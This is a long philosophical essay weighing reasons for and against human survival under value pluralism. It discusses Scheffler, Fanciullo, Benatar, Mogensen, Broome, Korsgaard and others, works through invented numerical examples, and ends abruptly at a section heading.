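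If humanity ended suddenly, some of your horror would be for people you love, who would die early. Scheffler's infertility case, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes the early deaths. Everyone becomes infertile, and humanity ends when the last living people die naturally. Scheffler thinks many activities would still seem pointless, and concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

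Scheffler is predicting how people would react, and even if he is right, their reaction might be mistaken. Depressed people also find things pointless that are well worth doing. Handfield also questions whether we need humanity to have a future or only need to believe that it has one. If belief is enough, an asteroid that nobody saw coming would cause earlier generations no loss of this kind.

Handfield still regards the loss of shared projects as the most powerful reason to prolong the species, and he offers a simple model of it. In a history of *n* generations, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

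*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods that the generation both produces and enjoys, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the shared goods it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last generation has private goods worth 6 and no shared goods. One more generation would give it shared goods worth 3, raising its wellbeing to 9. But the planet is failing, so the new generation would have private goods worth −8 and nobody to carry on its projects. The older generation would gain by having children, although the world might be better if it didn't. Handfield thinks this tragic conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because conditions will eventually become bad and stay bad.

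The philosopher James Lenman argued that, since some generation has to be the last, it makes no very obvious difference from an impersonal standpoint when the end comes. Handfield replies that each last generation would still gain from having successors. Those successors would in turn suffer the loss that comes with being last, but they would not have existed if humanity had ended sooner. He therefore thinks that such reasons consistently favour going on. He calls them partial, because they have most force for the people whose projects are at stake. A pluralist can count them, but they would also count in favour of creating a generation with wretched lives.

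According to Fanciullo, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity end would wrong earlier people who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future people exist and have lives worth living.

### Knowledge, art and progress

Perfectionists value excellent achievements for their own sake, apart from the happiness they bring. Frick mentions the view that van Gogh and Kafka made the world better through their art, although their lives did not go especially well for them. Finneron-Burns quotes Derek Parfit's description of people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. These people think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements would come in future centuries.

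Humanity could lose complex language, science and art without dying out. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves *Homo sapiens* alive but takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it all three. For a perfectionist who cares only about such achievements, this would be as bad as extinction.

Handfield distinguishes several things people might mean when they call progress good. If they mean that it should go on for as long as possible, they should prefer discovering the same chemical elements slowly to discovering them quickly, which is absurd. He thinks it more plausible that they care how high human achievement reaches. A longer history gives it more chances to rise, but that reason to continue no longer applies once humanity can go no higher, and the same concern might even favour an earlier end. The perfectionist Thomas Hurka remarks that many people think Muhammad Ali's career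 would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick.

A perfectionist can also value achievements below the highest ones, though. A student who comes to understand calculus has achieved something, even though Newton understood it before her. If achievements like hers count, this reason for survival lasts as long as people go on learning. It is also less vulnerable to the Ali example, since nobody thinks the student spoils what Newton did.

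### Extinction without killing

All these reasons can apply whether humanity ends in a war or because people stop having children. Others depend on how it ends. In an earlier paper, *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She assesses these objections using contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She accepts only the last two, which concern harms to existing people.

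Frick, by contrast, doesn't think extinction is wrong because of what it does to any individual, as Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) point out in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. But he and Finneron-Burns both deny that people can have an interest in being brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute this, and if they are right, the welfare of the unborn could be a basis for claims of its own.

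The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, discusses a scenario in which humanity ends because people choose to have no more children, and nobody suffers violence or has their preferences or consent violated. Finneron-Burns's objections would barely apply to that scenario. By contrast, people who became infertile against their will might well be traumatised, although nobody would have been killed.

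| Reason for continuing | Everyone is killed | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Living people's claims not to be hurt or killed | Applies | Does not apply |
| Psychological trauma | Applies if people see the end coming | Mostly absent |
| Future people's welfare | Applies | Applies |
| Humanity's final value | Applies | Applies |
| Conserving existing things | Applies | Applies, though the losses come more slowly |
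| Living people's shared projects | Applies | Applies, but less to those who no longer care about them |
| Knowledge and art | Applies | Applies |

A pluralist would say that only something comparably terrible could justify killing more than eight billion people. But her reason to protect people from a plague would be just as strong if humanity were certain to survive it. Handfield makes the same point about famine and war. The claims of living people are therefore a strong reason not to end humanity by killing them, but they don't give anyone a reason to produce another generation.

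If people freely stopped having children, a government might be able to prevent extinction only by forcing them to have some. Someone who gives substantial weight to humanity's final value might support generous help for parents and still think forced pregnancy unjustified. Her case would depend on how much freedom and bodily integrity matter compared with everything that would be lost in extinction.

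### Fanciullo's objection

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all think that human survival is valuable for some reason besides the welfare of future people. Fanciullo calls these views "additional value views" and argues that their defenders cannot say in a principled way how much the additional value is worth.

He starts with a future in which people go on being born into miserable lives, with no chance of improvement. Extinction seems clearly better, and he expects defenders of additional value to agree. He expects them still to prefer extinction if every life is just barely not worth living, but to prefer survival if every life is just barely worth living. Suppose we start with lives barely worth living and make them barely not worth living, one at a time. On the welfare aggregation view, survival stops being better than extinction at the midpoint, where total welfare is zero.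 If humanity has value of its own, this should happen only after total welfare has become negative.

In the future just past the midpoint, one more life has changed from barely good to barely bad. If the defender says this future is no better than extinction, then humanity's special value can't make up for even that one change, and it hardly seems worth positing. If she says it is better, she has to say how many more lives must go bad before it stops being better, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose a number.

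Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose there are 1,000 lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's existence adds a value of *V*. If *j* of the lives are bad, the future is better than extinction when

*V* + 1,000 − 2*j* > 0

If *V* is 100, the future is better than extinction as long as fewer than 550 lives are bad, but if *V* is 40, that threshold drops to 520. Fanciullo asks why anyone should choose 100 rather than 40.

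A pluralist who would rather not choose a single value of *V* could say that every value from 40 to 200 is reasonable. Then survival is better with fewer than 520 bad lives, extinction is better with more than 600, and the two are unranked in between. Fanciullo anticipates a reply of this kind, using Parfit's term "imprecise equality". He answers that the same problem returns at the upper limit, because the pluralist must still explain why extinction becomes better at 600 bad lives rather than 590. The only principled limit he can find would make extinction better only if every life were bad. One barely good life among countless bad ones would then leave the two unranked, which he rightly finds hard to believe.

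The lack of an exact exchange rate is less of a problem for a pluralist than it first appears. The doctor who had to choose between honesty and kindness couldn't have said exactly how much distress would justify a lie, but few people would conclude that honesty has no value of its own. If the lack of an exact rate counts against humanity's final value, it counts equally against honesty's, and against pluralism in general. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, since there may be a line that we can't identify. He still thinks we should be suspicious of them, because the welfare aggregation view gives straightforward answers. But it does so only once we have a figure for total welfare, which requires deciding how much grief a happy marriage makes up for and where a life stops being worth living. A pluralist may doubt that these questions have exact answers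 either.

She should worry more about the choices that such a value would sometimes support. If *V* is 100, a future with 540 bad lives and 460 good ones is better than extinction, even though its total welfare is −80. The 540 could reasonably ask why they should have bad lives so that humanity can continue, and telling them that values conflict would not answer their question. Handfield adds that if creating such people harms them, the usual limits on harming innocent people for our own benefit may forbid creating them.

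She could develop Frick's suggestion that bad lives might cancel the reason to continue, and reply that humanity's value declines as more of its members live badly. That would bring the cut-off closer to the midpoint without removing it. I think she has to accept that survival is sometimes better even when total welfare is slightly negative, because otherwise her other values could never outweigh welfare. Many people will find that a real drawback of the view. But she doesn't have to accept the future of endless misery, which lexical priority for bare survival would require her to choose.

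### How far the reasons support one another

Finding several reasons for survival strengthens the case for it in a way that the earlier example can show. Suppose we keep the weights *a*, *b* and *c* for achievement, freedom from suffering and wild nature, and add humanity's final value as a fourth consideration, with weight *d* and an invented lead of 6 for survival. Survival's overall lead becomes

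9*a* − 2*b* − 4*c* + 6*d*

Survival now ranks first under about 80 per cent of all possible weightings, up from about 57 per cent. Under the unanimity rule, survival wins only if every weight is more than 0.16, down from 4/15. Part of that drop comes from dividing the weight among four values instead of three, but the minimum also falls as a fraction of an equal share, from 80 per cent to 64 per cent. People with a wider range of priorities can therefore agree that survival is better.

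This works only if the new reason is distinct. Frick bases humanity's value partly on its ability to make art and science, so someone who adds it to perfectionist achievement may be counting the same art and science twice. Handfield suggests that Cohen's conservatism might also explain the attitudes Scheffler describes. If so, those two reasons aren't fully separate either. The people judging these reasons also have a stake in the answer. Handfield warns that if humanity ever became better off extinct, "motivated blindness" might keep people from seeing it.

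The reasons against extinction also tend to fail in the same circumstances. In a hopelessly wretched future, the welfare of future people counts in favour of extinction, the reason from final value is outweighed or cancelled, and people who are starving are unlikely to do much science. That leaves the wish to conserve existing things and the last generation's interest in having successors. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's essay, describes his conservative bias as not absolute, and Handfield expects much stronger reasons to outweigh it in the distant future. Handfield also thinks that the interest in having successors could then conflict with what would be best overall.

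So the agreement among these reasons doesn't give survival lexical priority. Several reasons together are harder to outweigh than one, but a large enough loss on the other side could still outweigh them. The agreement also doesn't show how large that loss would have to be. Mogensen notes that even people who are confident that survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much weight to give to reducing extinction risk relative to other priorities.

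## Reasons a pluralist has to count on the side of extinction

In the earlier worked example, extinction scored higher than survival on freedom from suffering, but only by two points out of ten. Several philosophers would call that lead far too small, and on some of their views no amount of human achievement could outweigh extinction's advantage on this value. A pluralist who counts freedom from suffering among her basic values can't ignore these views just because that value favours extinction.

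### The suffering that people cause

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May (2018) tentatively suggests that extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to a tragic hero such as King Lear, who does serious wrong but has the audience's sympathy as he falls. Humanity, in May's view, wrongs other animals by changing the climate, taking over their habitats and breeding them by the million in factory farms. He agrees that the end of art, science and human wonder would be a loss to the world. He therefore argues as a pluralist might, weighing several goods against suffering.

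To weigh the value of art and science, May asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to preserve Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. If there were a bomb in the Louvre and rescuers could save either several visitors or the art, he thinks hardly anyone would seriously consider saving the art. So unless humans matter vastly more than other animals, the harm we do to animals must be far greater than we would accept for the sake of Shakespeare and the sciences.

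The Shakespeare case partly tests something else. Someone may refuse to kill a person for the plays because killing the innocent is wrong, without having compared the value of a life with the value of *Hamlet*. The Louvre case avoids this problem, since the rescuers kill nobody, but it puts only one museum at stake. Extinction would end all making and enjoying of art, along with everything else people do. And we do accept some deaths for much less than that. Cities go on building concert halls although construction work kills people every year. (The builders, unlike the animals, agree to the risk.)

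May's complaints about habitats and farms can also support opposite conclusions. Mogensen cites an average decline of 28 per cent in the numbers of land vertebrates over about forty years. If wild animals have good lives, this counts heavily against humanity. But many species produce far more young than can survive, and some writers conclude that most wild animals' lives are not worth living. If they are right, which Mogensen thinks is far from settled, the decline prevents suffering, and May's case must rest mainly on farms.

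Factory farming could end without extinction. According to Kirkus Reviews (2024), May's later book proposes a smaller population and an end to rainforest deforestation and factory farming, and says that otherwise the world might be better off without us. The animals' suffering still counts in the comparison because factory farms may last a long time, and in 2018 May expected the harm to grow. But the strength of his reason depends on what people go on to do and on how much an animal's own good counts compared with a human being's.

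May's argument is about whether there should be future people. He doesn't ask living people to end their lives, since they have much to lose by dying.

### Living through all of it

Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether someone who could deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth should do so. Deflecting it might allow a quadrillion more human lives, an estimate he takes from Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, and far more animal lives. He judges this outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it himself, a test he borrows from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. If God offered him every pain and pleasure that will ever occur if the asteroid misses, he would not be eager to accept.

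This test suits someone who thinks only experiences matter. A person who lived through everything would feel the pleasure of proving a theorem, but the test gives no separate weight to the knowledge, or to humanity's final value if it has any. It also puts many people's experiences into one life. We might refuse such a life because we dread ten thousand years of toothache, although nobody in the actual future would have toothache for nearly that long. On the other hand, the person in the test gets everyone's pleasures as compensation for the suffering, which a child who dies in agony does not.

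Crisp then considers a single hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much pleasure and other good as you like. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that no amount of good could make up for the hour. If this seems exaggerated, perhaps we don't understand what such pain is like. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, concluded that he could not convey the pain. Harriet Martineau, during a remission from a painful tumour, found that she couldn't remember her own.

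These reports are a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks the answer is easy, but they don't show that agony outweighs everything. Some people who survive torture are later glad to be alive. That is a little evidence that good years can make up for terrible hours, though it is weak if Martineau was right about memory. Crisp says only that extinction might be good, and that we should therefore think about its value much more than we have.

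### If happy lives don't make the world better

Most people think there is a reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but no similar reason to have a child who would be happy. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes this view, the procreation asymmetry, as common sense. Applied to outcomes, it means that adding a bad life makes the world worse, other things being equal, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse.

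The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that counting misery as a reason against creating people, without counting happiness as a reason for creating them, favours extinction. Suppose people could either have children or let humanity end, and would be equally happy either way. A few of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable. That misery would count against having children, and the happiness of all the others would not count in favour, so it seems better to let humanity end.

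Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug misunderstands what it means for happy lives to be neutral. Holtug treats each of them as a zero in a sum. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, had already shown that this is wrong. Suppose we could add a second person to the world, at either welfare level 5 or level 6. If the world would be exactly as good as before in both cases, the two larger worlds would be equally good. But the world where she has 6 is better, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else. So "neutral" can't mean "equally good", and the worlds with and without her must be unranked.

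Mogensen uses this to answer Holtug directly. The table gives his numbers with invented names, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life, one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

"One bad life, one good" seems better than "Two modest lives", since the same people exist in both and Clara gains more than Ben loses. The procreation asymmetry implies that "Nobody new" is not better than "Two modest lives". So "Nobody new" is not better than "One bad life, one good" either, because if it were, it would also have to be better than "Two modest lives".

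Adding a miserable life together with a happy one need not make the world worse. To show that it does, Holtug needs a further assumption, which Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle, that something bad plus something neutral always adds up to something bad. Anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry has strong reason to reject this principle, even though it sounds obvious.

### Benatar's argument that every life is a harm

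Holtug's argument depends on a few people having miserable lives. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence harms everyone who has any pain at all. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, bases this on four claims:

1. Pain is bad when someone feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when someone feels it.
3. It is good for pain to be missing, even when there is nobody to enjoy the relief.
4. Missing pleasure is bad only if someone exists who is deprived of it.

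Benatar uses "good" in the third claim to mean better than the pain would have been. Never existing then has the advantage of avoiding pain, while existing has no advantage over it, because someone who never exists doesn't miss the pleasure. Benatar concludes that existence is a harm however pleasant the life. Thaddeus Metz objected that we would first need to know how much pain and pleasure a life contains, but Benatar thinks the amounts don't matter if never existing has all the advantages.

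Benatar supports the four claims by arguing that they explain things most of us already believe. Parents may regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret, for a child's sake, not having created a happy one. We are sad for people who suffer far away, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Rivka Weinberg gives another explanation of why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. She says we have obligations only to people who exist or will exist, so failing to create a happy person sets back nobody's interests. Benatar replies that she applies this principle selectively, because if we refrain from creating a miserable person, nobody exists who benefits from that either.

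Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow even if all four claims are true, so a pluralist needn't decide who is right. Mogensen compares two lives, each with two periods. The first has a welfare of 1 in both periods and no pain. The second has 5 in one period and −1 in the other. Benatar says a life with no pain is no worse than never existing. But the second life seems better than the first, since the large gain makes up for the small pain. If never existing were better than the second life, it would also be better than the painless one, which Benatar denies.

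To escape this, Benatar would apparently have to say that pain at one time is never worth bearing for greater happiness at another. That would mean a climber with sore feet could never be better off for having seen the view. Campbell Brown also derives dubious implications from Benatar's claims about painless lives.

If Benatar's inference worked, the pluralist would have to count all future human pain against survival, with no pleasure to offset it. Her other reasons for survival, such as knowledge and humanity's final value, would have to outweigh all that pain.

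### How neutrality absorbs harms and benefits

The intuition of neutrality, as Broome calls it, is the idea that adding people is neither good nor bad. It seems to explain how we make policy. When economists value safer roads, they count the lives saved but almost never the descendants those people will have. The intuition covers only lives within a neutral range of welfare, since we think it bad to add a life full of suffering, and some people think it good to add an extremely happy one.

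A formula for critical-level utilitarianism, which Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set out, can show what such a range does. A critical level *c* is the welfare at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If *n* future people all have welfare *w*, together they add

*n*(*w* − *c*)

We can treat a neutral range as a range of critical levels and apply the unanimity rule, so that survival is better than extinction only if it is better at every level in the range.

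Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, and that if humanity survives there will be 10 billion future people at level 8. Their lives add 80 billion at critical level 0 but subtract 20 billion at critical level 10, so survival and extinction are unranked.

Now suppose that survival requires people alive today to give up 5 billion in total welfare, perhaps to build shelters. If they made this sacrifice and nobody came after them, the result would be worse. But with the future people included, the totals are +75 billion and −25 billion, and the outcomes are still unranked. Adding the future lives means the sacrifice no longer makes the outcome worse, even though on this view those lives don't make the world better. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

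| Outcome if humanity survives, compared with extinction | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people at level 8 | +80 billion | −20 billion | Unranked |
| The same, with a loss of 5 billion to living people | +75 billion | −25 billion | Unranked |
| The same, with a gain of 15 billion to living people instead | +95 billion | −5 billion | Unranked |
| Future people at level 12 | +120 billion | +20 billion | Survival is better |
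| Future people at level 12, with a loss of 5 billion to living people | +115 billion | +15 billion | Survival is better |

With future people at level 8, the loss to people alive now could be much larger. If eight billion people are alive now, they could lose 79 billion points in total, or nearly ten each. That could take all of them from the top of the neutral range almost down to zero, and the outcome would still not be worse than extinction.

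Miserable lives change the result only if there are enough of them. Suppose some of the 10 billion people have welfare of −10 instead of 8. Survival and extinction stay unranked until about 4.4 billion people have welfare of −10. Beyond that, extinction is better at every critical level in the range. This supports Mogensen's answer to Holtug, whose example had only a few miserable people, but extinction could still be better in a future where misery is common.

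The gain of 15 billion in the table is a more serious problem for a pluralist who wants to defend survival. Mogensen points out that greedy neutrality absorbs good things as well as bad ones, and the good things may include her own reasons for survival. If humanity's final value were worth 15 billion on this scale, the outcomes would still be unranked, and it would have to be worth more than 20 billion to make survival better. With a quadrillion future people at level 8, the threshold would be 2 quadrillion, a hundred thousand times as much. So unless her other reasons grow with the population, a longer future of fairly good lives makes it harder for her to show that survival is better.

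Broome thinks we should give up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. We kept it so that we could ignore changes in population, but greedy neutrality doesn't let us. The Harvard Center for Ethics' summary of one of his lectures, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, warns that greedy neutrality threatens to swallow up our judgements about any policy that affects population. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), replies that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

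A pluralist already accepts that some outcomes are unranked, so greedy neutrality may surprise her less than it surprises Broome. But she doesn't have to accept such a wide neutral range. If it ran only from 0 to 5, future people at level 8 would add at least 30 billion, and survival would be better, but she would need a reason to stop at 5. The procreation asymmetry sets no upper limit, so if she accepts it in full, even lives at level 12 leave survival and extinction unranked.

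### Suffering that nothing outweighs

May's argument could fail simply because human lives contain enough good. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines an argument that some suffering is too bad for any amount of good to outweigh. Its conclusion is that there is a kind of tortured life so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives we add with it. Mogensen doesn't endorse this, but he derives it from two premises that many people would accept:

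1. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the result worse, even if each of these is only just not worth living.

The argument also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better.

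By the first premise, ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones. It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Suppose one were no worse than a million mildly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million. By the second premise, enough mildly bad lives outweigh any given number of good lives. One tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

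Mogensen doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports this conclusion. In the story, a city's perfect happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. He thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, not because no happiness could outweigh her misery. After all, leaving does nothing for her. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would destroy a city whose happiness owes nothing to her.

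The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst possible suffering. It adds that destroying a city may be bad for reasons besides the loss of happy lives, so the revised case doesn't test the value of those lives alone.

The future will very probably contain some tortured lives, unless we define such lives so strictly that there may never be one. If the conclusion is true, survival seems worse than an empty world. The comparison is less clear if animals would outlive us, since some of them may have tortured lives whether or not humans exist. The Center also argues that humanity might reduce extreme suffering overall, by abolishing it or by reducing the number of wild animals. It adds that killing everyone could be bad enough in itself to count against extinction.

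Mogensen shows that it helps a pluralist very little to deny that every two populations can be ranked. The other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. Even if that number were as high as ten billion, he cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. The expected number of tortured lives would then stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were less than one in a billion billion.

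A pluralist who follows Berlin in rejecting lexical priority has a better reason to resist the argument. The first premise gives avoiding the worst suffering lexical priority over avoiding milder suffering, and it would be odd for her to deny this priority to survival but grant it to freedom from agony. However, she then has to say how the two kinds of suffering compare. She could say that enough mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. This blocks the argument, but many people find it very hard to believe. Or she could say that the two populations are unranked. Then, given the second premise, a future with enough tortured lives is not better than the end of all sentient life, however blissful its other lives are.

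She could reject the second premise instead and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them. Mogensen represents each person's welfare by a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* covers deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and *b* covers minor pleasures and pains. To compare two populations, we add up each number separately, compare the totals for *a*, and look at *b* only to break ties. One life at (1, 0) and a billion lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which still ranks above an empty population at (0, 0). A tortured life would have a negative *a*, but enough deeply good lives could outweigh it.

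This would also answer part of May's case. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. In one study, about 28 per cent of the birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. But the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk judge that these chickens have lives worth living on average, and Mogensen expects that if they are wrong, they are not far wrong. If such lives are only barely bad, no number of them could outweigh the best human lives. Norwood and Lusk judge the lives of caged hens and most pigs to be worse than that, however, so the reply may not cover them. The reply also always puts one part of welfare ahead of another, and a follower of Berlin would object to that too.

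### What is left of survival's priority

If good can outweigh suffering, May's and Crisp's arguments count against survival but aren't decisive. A pluralist can grant this and still hold that survival is better, or even that it has threshold priority. If she gives it threshold priority, she has to count animal suffering towards the threshold, and a future could contain enough of it to pass that threshold.

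When future lives fall within a neutral range, survival is better than extinction only if the pluralist's other reasons are strong enough to overcome the neutrality. Otherwise threshold priority fails too, because survival can't outweigh other values if it isn't better than extinction. A presumption in favour of survival might still guide her choice. But presumptions usually apply while an argument is unfinished, and more argument won't rank two outcomes that really are unranked.

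If Benatar's conclusion were true, survival would lose its priority unless the pluralist's other reasons outweighed all future pain. But his premises don't establish that conclusion. Survival would also lose its priority if nothing could outweigh the worst suffering, at least when the alternative to survival is an empty world and nothing else makes extinction worse. Pluralism alone can't rule out this view of suffering, and anyone who follows Berlin in rejecting it must also give up lexical priority for survival.

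## Comparing human life with very different forms of life

If humans went extinct, foxes and crows would probably survive, and aliens or artificial minds might one day take our place. To rank a human world above any of theirs, a pluralist has to compare what is good for people with what is good for other kinds of creatures. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks many such comparisons make no sense.

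### Important to whom?

Korsgaard's book about our obligations to animals, *Fellow Creatures*, begins with the claim that goodness and importance are "tethered", meaning that everything good is good for someone and everything important is important to someone (Korsgaard 2022, *Précis of Fellow Creatures*). A review of the book, also titled *Fellow Creatures*, illustrates this with coffee, which matters because it matters to humans, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels. So anyone who claims that humans matter more than squirrels has to say to whom, since humans may well matter more to humans without mattering more to squirrels.

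In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard denies that this is relativism. Something can be good absolutely if it is good from every point of view. According to The New York Review of Books, she argues that the lives and happiness of all conscious creatures are good in this sense. The claim that humans matter more is therefore meaningful but very demanding because, as Sebo (2019) explains in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, humans would have to be more important to everyone, including the other animals. Korsgaard can think of only one kind of view that would make this remotely plausible, which is that everything else in the world somehow strives towards human good as its purpose.

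In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Carrots, for example, are good for rabbits but not for cats, so a cat isn't badly off without them. She uses this to answer the common claim that human lives are better because they include music and science. On her view, a rabbit isn't badly off without string quartets. In the earlier worked example, the world without people scored 0 for human achievement. If Korsgaard is right, the lack of human achievement isn't a misfortune for any animal living there.

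### What tethering does to a ranking of worlds

If value is tethered, we also can't add up what is good for different creatures. In Korsgaard's example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. If we give Bella some of Adam's chocolate, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9. The total goes from 12 to 14, but nobody experiences that total. The change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and Korsgaard thinks there is nothing more to say. On her view, we can justify a change as good only if it makes nobody worse off.

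Suppose a deer takes Bella's place, and human extinction would cut Adam's life short but give the deer back her valley. That is worse for him and better for her. Adding a thousand more deer doesn't change the verdict, because each deer's gain is good only for that deer. The worked example gave each world a single score for freedom from suffering, covering people and animals together, and Korsgaard would reject that score. The unanimity rule doesn't avoid this objection, because every weighting starts from scores of this kind.

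Worlds that have no inhabitants in common are even harder to compare. Korsgaard describes one world where the population suits the available resources, everyone who wants work has it, and people live in democracies. In another, overcrowding has led to hunger and tyranny. If nobody lives in both, the first isn't better for anyone. Considered simply as imaginary worlds, she says, neither is better, and we can't compare them at all.

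She knows this sounds odd, and her solution is to ask which of the two worlds we would create if we could. Anyone who is going to create sentient beings owes them the best world she can make, so the first world is better for "whoever gets created". On this account, the first world is better because we should choose it, rather than the other way round.

This works well for a choice between happy and miserable people. It is less useful for a choice between happy people and equally happy aliens, since whoever is created will do well. It also doesn't seem to apply to an empty world, because only a creator who is going to create somebody has the duty. A pluralist who accepts tethering would therefore have trouble using the good lives of future people to argue that survival is better than an empty world. She would have to rely mainly on the value of survival to people who already exist, for example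 through the shared projects that Scheffler and Handfield describe.

Tethering does give the living some protection. Korsgaard says that wiping out the overcrowded world and replacing it with the happier one would be better for nobody and worse for the many who died early. She similarly objects to proposals to redesign wild animals so that they no longer eat one another, comparing this to gentrification because it moves one community out so that a "more morally tractable" one can move in. On her view, then, aliens' greater happiness would be no reason to kill us and make room for them. But if people stopped having children, nobody would die early, so this protection would not apply.

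A pluralist doesn't have to accept tethering. It conflicts with the idea that knowledge is good whether or not it is good for anyone, and may well conflict with Frick's view that humanity has final value. Even someone who agrees that everything good is good for some creature can doubt that this rules out comparisons between creatures. Suppose you can spare one stranger a month of agony or another stranger a stubbed toe. The benefits go to different people, but nearly everyone would say that more is at stake for the first.

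Korsgaard comes close to allowing such comparisons. She suggests that an animal's self can be more or less unified, and that things can go both better and worse for a creature with a more unified self. This might explain why we would rescue a person before some other animal, without implying that people are more important. But if more can be at stake for one creature than for another, that seems to give us a basis for sometimes judging one world better than another. Her argument is strong against the bare claim that humans matter more than other animals, but less convincing as a reason to give up ranking worlds altogether.

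### Moral status, high and equal

Mogensen describes a popular view that a mouse's pain and a man's pain count the same if they are equally intense and last equally long, because pain is pain. He lists Shelly Kagan among the philosophers who disagree. They think moral status comes in degrees, so a similar harm or benefit counts for more when it happens to a creature with higher status.

Some invented numbers show how steep this hierarchy might need to be. Suppose a valley can support either 1,000 people with a welfare of 8 each or 100,000 deer with a welfare of 2 each. If all welfare counts equally, the deer win by 200,000 to 8,000. If a deer's welfare counts for only a fraction *s* of a person's, the human valley is better when

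8,000 > 200,000*s*

which means that *s* must be less than 0.04, or one twenty-fifth. A pluralist would want to know why it should be so low. If every value of *s* from 0.01 to 0.1 is reasonable, the two valleys are unranked on welfare alone. She may also doubt that anyone can measure the welfare of people and deer on one scale. Korsgaard would ask from whose point of view the deer count for less.

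A hierarchy may not put humans at the top either. If status rises with mental ability, sufficiently clever aliens could rank as far above us as we do above deer, and the same reasoning would favour giving them the valley. Robert Nozick argued similarly against meat-eaters that if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than us, much cleverer visitors may eat us. Bernard Williams answered that a meat-eater might care about how much an animal understands, rather than how much less it understands than we do. A defender of hierarchy could similarly say that status stops rising once a creature can reason and plan. Humans would then rank above deer and level with the aliens, and status would give no reason to prefer a human world to an alien one.

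Mogensen also cites Kagan for the view that having preferences may be enough for moral status, even without conscious feeling. If so, a planet run by machines that had preferences but felt nothing would still contain beings with moral status.

The philosopher Paul Taylor rejected hierarchies of this kind. According to the course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he held that every organism has equal inherent worth, whether or not it can feel. In *Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1986) imagines the Earth after humans have gone. The lakes and oceans slowly become clean, and after many centuries even radioactive waste might stop doing harm. He writes that, from the standpoint of the whole community of life, the end of the human epoch would most likely be greeted with a hearty "Good riddance!"

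Equal worth doesn't support this verdict by itself, because human organisms have the same worth as any others and their loss counts too. If we added up the worth of every organism, the total would depend almost entirely on bacteria. According to the notes, Taylor also gave moral standing to individual organisms and not to species or ecosystems, so it is strange for him to appeal to the community's "true interest". Individual organisms have different interests. Salmon might do better without us, but head lice live only on people and would die out when we did. (May's complaint about animal suffering avoids this problem because it concerns particular animals.) If Taylor is right that humans are not superior, a pluralist has one less argument for survival, but that isn't a reason to want extinction.

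### Williams on taking our own side

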